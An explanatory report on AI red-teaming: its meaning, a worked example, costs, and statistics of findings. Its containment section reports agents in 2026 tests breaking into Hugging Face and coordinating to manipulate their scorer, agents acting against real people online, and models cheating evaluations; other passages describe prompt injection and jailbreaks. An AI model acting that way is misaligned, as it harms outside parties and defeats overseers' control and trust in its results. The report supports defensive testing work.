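# Investing in AI red-teaming: costs, priorities, skilled people and access for smaller organisations

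## What AI red-teaming involves and what it can show

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary or a careless user might. Testers record the failures they can reproduce, called findings, so that somebody can fix them before they do harm. Most of the funding for this work comes from developers, which build models, and deployers, which put models, often someone else's, into products or services. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in its discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) that every major developer claimed to red-team its models, but that no industry standard for doing so existed.

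### From war games to language models

The name comes from military exercises. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report to the Pentagon, counted not only surrogate adversaries as red teams, but also devil's advocates who attack their own organisation's plans and outsiders who supply independent judgement.

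Computer security mostly adopted the idea of a surrogate adversary. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency with the first such teams in the 1980s, but the practice is older. *Thirty Years Later*, by Karger and Schell, reprints a 1974 US Air Force report on the weaknesses of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. The current glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation in order to improve its defences.

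AI developers borrowed the word from there, and its meaning loosened. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) reported after holding a workshop in December 2024 that many people take an AI red team to be simply a group that tries to get unwanted outputs from a generative model. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming no more narrowly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

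*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined what people call red-teaming, using six exercises with public reports and 104 research papers. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before a model's release; in others, crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some organisations ran a single round, and others used early results to direct later rounds. Only half published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The paper concluded that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", but it also found that all six exercises turned up harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Red-teaming can therefore be useful, but the term covers such varied work that a buyer learns almost nothing from hearing that a model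 was red-teamed unless the details are given.

### Safety, security and the neighbouring kinds of test

Security red-teaming looks for ways to steal from a system, tamper with it or hijack it. Safety red-teaming looks for harmful behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. CSET's separate guidance on designing exercises gives an example of each. In the security example, an office assistant with access to company email follows instructions hidden in a message and sends private data to an attacker. In the safety example, a general chatbot gives false legal advice, and a user who relies on it in court is fined.

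An AI model and the ordinary software around it need different experts to test them, but they often need to be covered in the same test because attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whichever part that is. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its main reason for merging AI red teams with traditional cybersecurity red teams.

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model so people can compare their scores. Ofcom's example is AI Safety, a test from the industry group MLCommons with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red-teamers change their questions as they go, so they can follow up a weakness more easily, but their results are less useful for ranking models. A capability test measures what a model can do, for instance how much it helps a novice attack a computer network. A red team would test whether the model's safeguards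 stop the novice from getting that help. CSET warns that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

An audit checks whether an organisation follows a rule, such as a requirement to record every change to a model. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from computer security against confusing audits with red-teaming, because staff who mistake the red team for auditors may tell the team less about possible weaknesses. A penetration test is closer to red-teaming. The University at Albany (2019) defines penetration testing as seeking ways around the security features of an application, system or network, and red-teaming as any simulation of an adversary's decisions that serves to improve defences.

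### One exercise from start to finish

The following example and its figures are invented. A retailer of heaters and cookers runs a customer-service assistant on its website, using a language model rented from a developer. The assistant answers questions, looks up orders and reads emails that customers forward to it.

The retailer starts with a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm with or to the system, how, and which harms count. Its managers use past complaints and a list of everything the assistant can read and do to identify two threats. An outsider might get the assistant to reveal another customer's address. The assistant might also tell a customer who reports a burning smell from a heater that it is safe to keep using it. CSET treats this step as the core of the design because it determines which tests are fair and which replies count as failures. Anything the threat model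 leaves out, such as false promises about refunds, will probably go untested.

Engineers then build a copy of the assistant for the testers to use, with the same model version, filters and connections as the live one but with fictitious customers. They also agree on rules of engagement, which cover what the testers may do, when they must stop and whom they call. Because the copy stays fixed, later findings can all refer to the same system. CSET suggests giving testers a second copy with the safeguards off, because comparing the two shows how much the safeguards do. A deployer that rents its model may be able to switch off only the filters it added itself.

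The testers Ofcom lists are generalists such as software testers, specialists in the harm being tested, and engineers who can automate parts of the work. The retailer picks a security tester, a heating engineer who can recognise dangerous advice, and someone from the call centre who knows how customers write. The choice of testers also affects which harms are missed. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers on a time limit kept returning to harms that were quick to produce and could neglect harder ones.

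The team writes 60 opening messages by hand. Some are plain questions, and others use known classes of attack, such as role play or instructions hidden in a forwarded email. Software then turns them into 1,200 variants, half for each threat, and runs them all. Using software, often another AI model, to generate and run the attempts is called automated red-teaming. The result is a log of every message and reply.

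A person or a model then has to decide which replies were failures. The retailer uses a model, and staff check its work. For the address threat, the model flags 18 of 600 replies, and staff agree with 12 of the flags. This suggests an attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that produced the failure, of 12/600, or 2%. But staff also read 100 of the 582 replies the model passed and find one more leak. If that proportion holds, the model missed about six leaks, and the true rate is nearer 18/600, or 3%. This estimate is rough because it is based on a single missed leak, but an unchecked grader could easily have been wrong by that much.

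Real graders can be much worse. Ofcom reports that one popular hate-speech detector misidentified 87% of the hate speech in a test set. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that more than half of the tools that could run tests used AI graders. It found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the grades were.

The report presents findings drawn from the log. Each finding gives the messages that caused the failure, how often the same messages cause it again, the version tested and who would be harmed. Feffer and colleagues ask that any such report cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, the fixes that follow from it, and what other tests the system has been through.

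Fixing problems takes engineers and a manager with the authority to delay a launch. The retailer can fix both of its problems without a better model. It restricts the assistant to the logged-in customer's orders, so a hijacked assistant cannot reveal anyone else's address. It also adds a filter that answers any mention of burning with a fixed warning and a phone number. Sinha and colleagues recommend designs of this sort because many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and the system around the model has to be safe despite them.

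The last step is a retest to see whether the fix holds. The team reruns the old attempts, adds new variants in case the fix only stops the old ones, and tries ordinary questions to see whether the filter now blocks people who want a new burner for their cooker. The team then marks each finding as open or closed. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming without this loop a performance. Ofcom cites a 2023 finding by the monitoring company NewsGuard that chatbots from OpenAI and Google produced as many false narratives as they had five months before, even though both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. The retailer will need another retest whenever its filters or tools change, or the developer updates the model.

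### What a result proves

If the retest finds nothing, the retailer's managers will know only that none of the messages their team tried extracted an address. A message they didn't try might still do so.

Red-teaming can prove that a particular version of a system has a weakness, since one reproducible failure is enough, but it cannot guarantee that the system has none, because some inputs will always be untested. CSET made the same point after its December workshop, noting that a result is therefore a snapshot under particular conditions. It added that people tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe, rather than just a promise to measure its safety.

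If a red team finds no flaws, that is still some evidence that the system can resist attack, and its strength depends on how many attempts the team made and how closely they resembled the attacks the system will face. CSET's design guidance compares red-teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault. If the team only tries to pick the lock and fails, that is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether an employee could be persuaded to open the vault.

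An exercise can also find no problems because its organisers wanted that result. The Defense Science Board describes the war games that the Japanese navy held in May 1942 for its planned attack on Midway. The presiding admiral overruled the umpires when their rulings hurt the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carrier force would respond to enemy carriers on its flank, the situation it later met at Midway, the answer was vague and nobody followed it up.

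Red-teaming is also limited in scope. Workshop participants noted that most exercises test a model in isolation, while much of the harm depends on what surrounds it. For example, how much a language model helps a cyberattacker depends partly on the network under attack, which a test of the model alone leaves out. The retailer therefore can't treat a clean result from the model's developer as evidence that its order look-up is safe, because the developer has never seen the look-up.

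A red-team finding shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses* reports that a team at Sandia National Laboratories broke into, or devised successful mock attacks on, 35 out of 35 information systems over two years. If a skilled team nearly always gets in, how hard it had to work distinguishes good systems from bad ones better than whether it got in. CSET suggests measuring this effort by comparing the prompts needed to get past successive versions of a model's safeguards.

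A finding also depends on agreement about what counts as a failure. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues read, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private information. Anyone would count a leaked address as a finding, but graders may not agree on a reply that one thinks callous and another thinks brisk.

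### Does there have to be an adversary?

Participants in the CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red-teaming uses adversarial methods, though CSET notes that some researchers disagree. For Sinha and colleagues, emulating a realistic attacker defines red-teaming and brings to it the discipline of cybersecurity. Majumdar and colleagues think cybersecurity narrowed the idea. They describe red-teaming as a collaborative exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

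Military history supports the broader reading, since devil's advocates counted as red teams long before chatbots existed. Some failures support it too. Ofcom includes ordinary use among its test scenarios and mentions Google's AI search summaries, which told people, with no attacker involved, that eating rocks can be healthy. A strictly adversarial exercise at the retailer would cover the addresses but not the heater. The narrow reading is more practical in one way, because a company can hire someone to "get hold of another customer's address" and grade the result, while "think critically about the whole project" could cost any amount. A written threat model that includes careless users has most of the benefits of both readings.

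### Who does the work, and what there is to decide

Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), define AI red-teaming as evaluation by third parties. In practice the term covers insiders as well:

- Internal teams at developers and deployers. They know the system best, but Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicting interests may keep them from ever recommending that a release be blocked.
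- Contractors, from crowdworkers to specialists. Meta assembled 350 people to test its Llama 2 model, of whom about 20 were an internal team. Snap, the social media company, instead offered a bounty, a payment to outside hackers for each valid finding.
- Government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and the safeguards on them, and CISA has begun to receive requests for security tests of language models.
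- Volunteers, as at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, which hosted the largest public exercise up to that time. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) makes the case for more of this, on the ground that red-teaming aims to cover all the ways in which a system might do harm.

Anyone with a budget for red-teaming has four decisions to make. The first is which systems to test, since the retailer's assistant can reach customers' addresses but a tool that drafts its adverts cannot. The second is how much testing to do, whether 60 messages or 60,000, and whether once or after every change. The third is who or what should do the testing, because the heating engineer, the software and an outside firm will each find different things. The fourth is what to share, because other deployers of the same model may have the same weakness, but attackers may also read what is published. Cost affects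 all four decisions, but there is little public information about it. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined came with a complete account of what it had cost.

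## What a red-team exercise costs

Developers, institutes and testing firms have published enough prices to estimate the cost of an exercise by adding up its parts. Fixed costs come before the first test and do not depend on the number of tests. They cover the threat model, the test environment, legal work, secure handling of results that could help an attacker, and containment, which means keeping the system under test from affecting anything outside the test. Variable costs grow with each expert hour or automated attempt, and cover testers' time, use of the model, grading and retests.

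The total is

C = F + hw + n(m + g) + R

where:

- C is the cost of the whole exercise and F is the fixed cost.
- h is the number of hours that experts work, and w is what one hour costs.
- n is the number of automated attempts, m is the average cost of running one, and g is the average cost of grading one.
- R is the cost of retests after the fixes.

Suppose the heater retailer wants a bigger exercise than its first one, with 10,000 automated attempts. The figures are again invented. Preparation costs $40,000, and testers work 200 hours at $200 an hour. Each attempt costs $0.10 to run, including grading of the reply by a model. People then check 500 of the replies at $4 each, or $2,000 in total, so g averages $0.20 per attempt. The managers set aside a quarter of the variable cost for retests.

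| Part of the bill | Calculation | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs (F) | – | $40,000 | 43% |
| Expert hours (hw) | 200 × $200 | $40,000 | 43% |
| Attempts and grading, n(m + g) | 10,000 × ($0.10 + $0.20) | $3,000 | 3% |
| Retests (R) | ¼ × ($40,000 + $3,000) | $10,750 | 11% |
| Total (C) | – | $93,750 | 100% |

Automated attempts are very cheap in this example. Doubling them to 20,000, with people checking the same proportion, would add $3,750, including retests. Having people grade all 10,000 replies would add $47,500, half the original bill. So the retailer can save far more by finding a grading model it can trust than by reducing the number of attempts. A second round that reused all the preparation would cost $53,750, but an organisation with only one small system to test may never benefit from that saving.

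### Before the first test

Writing a threat model can take more expert time than the testing that follows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's most capable model, describes a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped define how future models might assist an expert who wanted to make a new pathogen. At eight hours a day, that is 400 hours, or $80,000 at the retailer's rate, for part of one threat model. Few deployers need a workshop like this, and the retailer can write most of its threat model from its complaints file.

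Test environments vary even more in price. The retailer needs a copy of its assistant and some fictitious customers, but testing whether a model can find serious, unpublished software flaws requires a supply of such flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that to build such a test responsibly, he would have to buy information about the flaws on the exploit market. He said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. By that one evaluator's estimate, a single flaw costs about as much as the retailer's whole exercise, and a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before testing began.

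Fixed costs also recur. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that models are outgrowing established measures of their hacking ability. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, because recent models score too well on them to be told apart. Cisco, the networking company, told Axios that it had built a new benchmark for its own security models because it had no better way to measure them. A funder who pays for a test environment should therefore expect to pay for much of it again within a few generations of models.

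Handling dangerous results becomes expensive when the tests succeed, because someone has to confirm each flaw, store the details safely and correspond with the people who maintain the software. This work isn't needed when a test leaks only a fictitious address. During OpenAI's own tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI reported them to the maintainers and withheld the product names, since some systems may still lack a fix. Irregular, a security company that tested the same model, is reporting flaws that Astra found in browsers, phones and cloud databases.

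### Expert hours and computing time

The best published figure for expert time concerns GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reported in its April 2026 system card that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) needed six hours of expert red-teaming to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. If one person did the work at the retailer's rate, the finding cost $1,200 in wages. This covers one finding by a practised team with special access, and excludes what the institute had already spent on building that team.

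In the same episode, OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but AISI's retest could not verify that the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. A budget with no room for a second attempt at R would have left the fix without outside confirmation. Retests also grow over time, because every finding from one release adds to the list for the next. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, tried systematic variations on established attacks and searched for new ones.

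Information on red-teamers' fees is harder to find than information on their hours. Four private red-teaming organisations tried to jailbreak Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI's account of their work describes their access in some detail but doesn't state their pay.

It does report that one measured portion of the automated red-teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours (on an Nvidia A100 chip or its equivalent). That figure covers only the model being tested, not the models that generated the attacks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from a coalition of evaluation researchers, assumes $1.50 an hour for a smaller chip than the A100 and $2.50 for a larger one. At those rates the 200,000 hours would cost between $300,000 and $500,000, though OpenAI may well pay less for its own machines. Running the attempts took about 1% of the retailer's budget,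 whereas at a frontier developer, computing for one part of the automated work can cost several times the retailer's entire exercise.

### Why agents cost more than chatbots

An attempt on a chatbot may be one message and one reply. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. At each step it reads what has happened so far, chooses and calls a tool, and takes in the result. One attempt can therefore use thousands of times as much text as a single question, which raises m. The test environment also needs working tools and accounts that somebody can reset after each attempt, which raises F.

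Short automated attacks are among the cheapest exercises. Netguru, a software company that sells AI development, ran an open-source red-teaming tool against its own sales agent. *AI Security Testing Costs Overview* puts the cost of the fullest set of tests, 24,780 attempts, at about $1,239 and that of a reduced set of 1,227 attempts at about $61. Both figures are the vendor's estimates. They assume that each attempt uses 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) at $10 per million tokens, or five cents an attempt. Netguru adds that the smaller sets need more manual review, so the cost of expert hours offsets part of the saving.

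Longer tasks cost dollars per attempt. According to Hugging Face, the 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. These runs measured how well agents performed and did not try to make them misbehave, but tokens cost the same either way. If each of the retailer's 10,000 attempts cost $1.84, its bill would rise from $93,750 to $115,500, and fixed costs would fall from 43% to 35% of the total.

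AISI's cyber tests are longer still. One requires a model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with either of two Anthropic Claude Opus models. Ten thousand such runs would cost about $850,000. In April 2026 AISI reported an average of ten runs each for the leading models.

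Estimates of these costs can be badly wrong. One widely repeated figure put a 100-million-token attempt by Mythos Preview, a stronger and more expensive Anthropic model, at $12,500. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this figure prices every token as text the model writes. Most of an agent's tokens are text it reads, which is cheaper, and developers usually discount text the model has read before. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, notes that Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, whose best run cost about $80. With a similar mix of reading and writing, a Mythos run would have cost around $400. Buyers should ask for the bill from a trial run before estimating costs from a list price and a token limit.

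For shorter cyber tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, reports an average cost of about $10 a run and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. Irregular's own tests cost from under $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. A single run is cheap, but repeating many tasks many times is expensive. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks in AISI's full set would cost $4,800 for every model tested.

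Stopping runs early saves money but can miss successes. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is very low, because almost no attempts succeed, and when the limit is very high, because agents keep using tokens after a mistake they can't recover from. The limit with the lowest cost per success lies in between, and an evaluator can look for it on a few tasks before paying for the full set.

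Grading also costs more, because the record of an agent's work is long. In PaperBench, a test in which agents try to reproduce published research, Hugging Face puts the cost of running one agent at about $400 a paper. Grading the result costs $66 with a small model as judge and about $830 with a larger one, so grading can cost twice as much as the run itself. Someone may also need to read how an agent reached a recorded success, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

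Agents also behave inconsistently, so a single run is weak evidence. On a customer-service test called τ-bench, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Researchers have shortened tests made of fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models. The best reduction for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Red teams can probably save even less this way, since they are looking for rare failures rather than a ranking, and rare failures are easy to miss when most of the test is cut.

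### Limits that money does not remove

The formula assumes that testers can make as many attempts as they can pay for, but outside evaluators often can't. Some told Axios that developers now give them days with a new model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to get. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage cap.

Long tasks make this worse. Bowley notes that the Opus 4.6 run that cost $80 took about ten hours. If a shared connection could carry only one run at a time, ten runs would take more than four days and cost $800. An evaluator with a week and a $100,000 grant would run out of time with most of the grant unspent.

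Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, attributed the short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to evaluators' need to stay on good terms with companies, which are not obliged to let outsiders test unreleased models. If he is right, a funder who wants more outside testing may achieve more by negotiating a longer window or a higher usage cap than by adding to the evaluator's computing budget. The same grant could also pay for preparing tests before the window opens.

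### Containment after the incidents of 2026

Until recently, containment was a minor cost in most tests of language models, because only the tester would read anything harmful that a chatbot without tools wrote. In the summer of 2026, agents took actions during tests that affected real organisations, and evaluators had to reconsider how much they spent on containment.

In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board as they tried to do well on the test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who examined the incident, said the agents kept going after they found the answers so they could understand and manipulate the system that scored them.

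The three researchers who conducted the inquiry spent six days on OpenAI's premises with the messages and 1,300 transcripts. At eight hours a day and the retailer's rate of $200 an hour, their time would cost about $29,000. They still had to rely on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in, to get through the material. They concentrated on a single week in July, although OpenAI had seen signs of agents leaving their test environments as early as May.

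AISI had its own incident the same month, with a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so none had escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope.

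Both organisations have since made their tests more expensive to set up. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber tests, and staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. They will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI now requires work with Astra and other cyber models to take place in isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

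Monitoring adds to the cost of every attempt. AISI's general security monitoring detected the agents' actions only after they had happened, so the institute is introducing a system that monitors each test as it runs and can block an action. OpenAI monitors Astra's use of tools internally and for customers, and says the customer system has a "significant compute cost". It also paused internal work that did not meet its new rules. The pause took up staff time even if it used no computing.

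Suppose better containment adds $20,000 to the retailer's fixed cost, and monitoring adds 16 cents to the agent version's cost of $1.84 per attempt. The bill would rise from $115,500 to $137,500. These figures are also invented, but in any exercise with short attempts, most of the increase would come from preparation. The retailer could avoid much of it by using a test copy with no outgoing connections except to the model itself, because its assistant only looks up orders and answers questions. Containment needs to match what a system can reach, so a customer-service assistant does not need the precautions of a hacking test.

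Offline tests can reveal a great deal. Irregular says it tested Astra without access to the public internet, and the model still solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware. But AISI objects that a capable human attacker would have the internet, so a test without it may understate the danger. Offline tests also take more preparation, because evaluators need local copies of whatever the agent would otherwise download.

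Evaluators should be wary of saving money by letting a model use the open internet to find new flaws. One AI developer suggested doing this with its own model when Canal brought up the price of undisclosed flaws. It would save $50,000 or more per flaw, but it would put the risk on the owners of whatever systems the model probed.

Cotra regards relying on better test environments alone as a "losing battle", since agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motives stay the same. Her argument implies that containment good enough for one model has to be tested again for the next, so its cost recurs along with the rest of F, at least until developers can train models that do not try to get out.

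### Which costs are falling and which are rising

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that it falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. In AISI's July 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a freely downloadable model released five months later, cost $0.28 at its maker's prices. Both models solved these tasks every time.

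Red teams get only part of this saving. They can use a cheaper model to write attacks or grade replies, if it works well enough, but they have to test the model that people will use. New leading models are still expensive. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Better methods help more directly. OpenAI says that its newer automated attackers find more with the same amount of computing, and Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of its predecessor's, assuming the same price per token for both.

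Longer tasks, however, raise m. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, a task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. At the $0.85 per million tokens implied by the Opus runs, the minute's task costs less than a cent, the hour's task a few dollars, and the week's work $850 or more. Token prices would have to fall by a factor of hundreds to keep m level as tests moved from an hour's work to a week's. AISI has shown this relationship only for cyber and software tasks, with a good deal of variation, so it may not hold for an agent that books travel.

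The price of expert time has not fallen in the same way, and long tasks use more of it. Evaluators measure how hard a task is by timing people doing it. One expert working through AISI's 20-hour network attack would cost $4,000 at the retailer's rate, nearly 50 times as much as the $85 model run. In May 2026, the set of tasks AISI used to track progress had only six of eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them. Experts also have to build the networks, decide whether an unusual success was legitimate, and confirm the flaws a model reports.

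These trends make it hard for public funders to decide when to pay for testing. Cottier estimates that thorough evaluation of the leading models costs millions of dollars a year, while the abilities it uncovers soon become cheap for everyone. If funders wait, the same tests will cost much less, but by then a great many people will be able to afford the same abilities.

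## What more testing finds, by hand and by machine

The first hours of an exercise usually find more than the same number of hours later on, because testers soon use up the failures that are easy to trigger. A simple formula describes how findings grow with effort:

D(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λt))

where:

- D(t) is the number of different types of failure that the team can expect to have found after t hours.
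- λ is the rate at which the team finds a given type, in finds per hour.
- Σ means adding up over every type of failure the system has, each with its own λ.

The formula assumes that the team is equally likely to find a given type in any hour. The chance of having missed it after t hours is then e^(−λt), so the chance of having found it is 1 − e^(−λt).

If a common type has a λ of 0.5 per hour and a rare one has a λ of 0.005, the team has a 99% chance of finding the common type within 10 hours and a 5% chance of finding the rare one. Within 100 hours, the chances are about 100% and 39%. The team needs about 600 hours for a 95% chance of finding the rare type, which costs $120,000 at the heater retailer's rate of $200 an hour.

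Suppose the retailer's assistant has 10 types of failure as common as the first and 40 as rare as the second. These figures are invented, like all the retailer's figures in this section.

| Hours worked | Types found so far | New types per hour at that point | Cost of the next new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.2 | $38 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 0.22 | $890 |
| 100 | 25.7 | 0.12 | $1,650 |
| 600 | 48.0 | 0.01 | $20,000 |

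By the tenth hour, new findings have slowed to less than a twentieth of their original rate. It would be natural to conclude that the system is nearly clean, but 38 of its 50 types are still there. The slowdown only shows that the common ones have run out. From then until the hundredth hour, the cost of a new type does not even double. A manager deciding when to stop therefore needs to know what a rare failure would cost, as well as how fast findings are coming in. (A tool called optstop, from AISI, automates a simpler decision, ending a test once its estimates are precise enough.)

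Real success rates differ by more than the factor of 100 in this example. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 30 challenges on Crucible, a free website where people try to get past the protections on language models. On the easiest challenge 28% of attempts succeeded, more than 900 times the rate of 0.03% on the hardest. At 0.03%, a success takes about 3,300 attempts on average, while the median user made 18 in total.

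The rate also depends on who is looking. A heating engineer may spot dangerous advice within minutes that would take a security tester days to find. When findings level off, the method may have reached its limit while many failures remain. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search that kept finding new failures after competing methods had levelled off. If nobody on a team would think to look for some type of failure, the team's λ for that type is zero, and extra hours will not help.

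### What a clean result rules out

If a test finds no failures and its inputs are a random sample of what users will send, a calculation called the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, since e^(−3) is 0.0498. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, at least one failure would turn up more than 95% of the time. So after n clean tests, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

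So 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. The retailer pays 30 cents to run and grade each attempt, so these tests would cost it $900. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses would take three million tests without a failure and cost $900,000.

Small samples can miss much higher failure rates. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent 50 standard harmful requests in English to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and got no unsafe replies. The upper limit on the failure rate is 6% by the rule of three and 7.1%, or one request in 14, by Gaikwad's slightly different formula.

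The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. In the retailer's first exercise, the grader caught 12 leaks and missed an estimated six. If a grader catches only two thirds of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 4.5/n, so 3,000 tests with no detected failures give a limit of 1,500 failures in a million.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The rule of three suits the retailer's heater problem, because customers who report a burning smell are not trying to get bad advice. It does not suit the theft of addresses, because an attacker can try as often as the website allows. If each try has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 tries have a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also reuse and share a message that works. Such a message might make up fewer than one in a million ordinary messages and still work nearly every time an attacker sends it.

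Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not random. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes research on a broad set of recent defences that had blocked almost every attack in tests with fixed attacks. When attackers adapted to each defence, more than 90% of their attacks succeeded. A buyer who reads "0% attack success" in a vendor's brochure should ask whether the testers were allowed to change their attacks after seeing the defence.

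### Forecasting failures that no test has produced yet

Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each input came to causing a failure. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so it may refuse 99 times and give a harmful answer on the hundredth. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test would probably record a pass both for a query that produces the behaviour once in 50 answers and for one that produces it once in a billion.

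Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that these grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. They turn each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous queries. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, its logarithm lies roughly on a straight line:

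log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. The worst of n queries can be expected to have a score that only 1 in n queries exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which they can calculate for any n, including values far larger than the sample size.

This means −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries fails once in 3,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 fails once in 55. In natural logarithms, −log p has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, it will be 2 for the worst of 10,000 queries, a failure rate of 14%, and 1 for the worst of 100,000, a failure rate of 37%. The developer can therefore predict a serious problem even though no query has yet failed more than once in 55 attempts.

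To check the method, the researchers had a Claude model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four Claude models, they then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time.

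The method's estimates were off by an average of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. The probabilities were so small, though, that the average error always stayed below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This difference matters because underestimates can lead a developer to release something dangerous.

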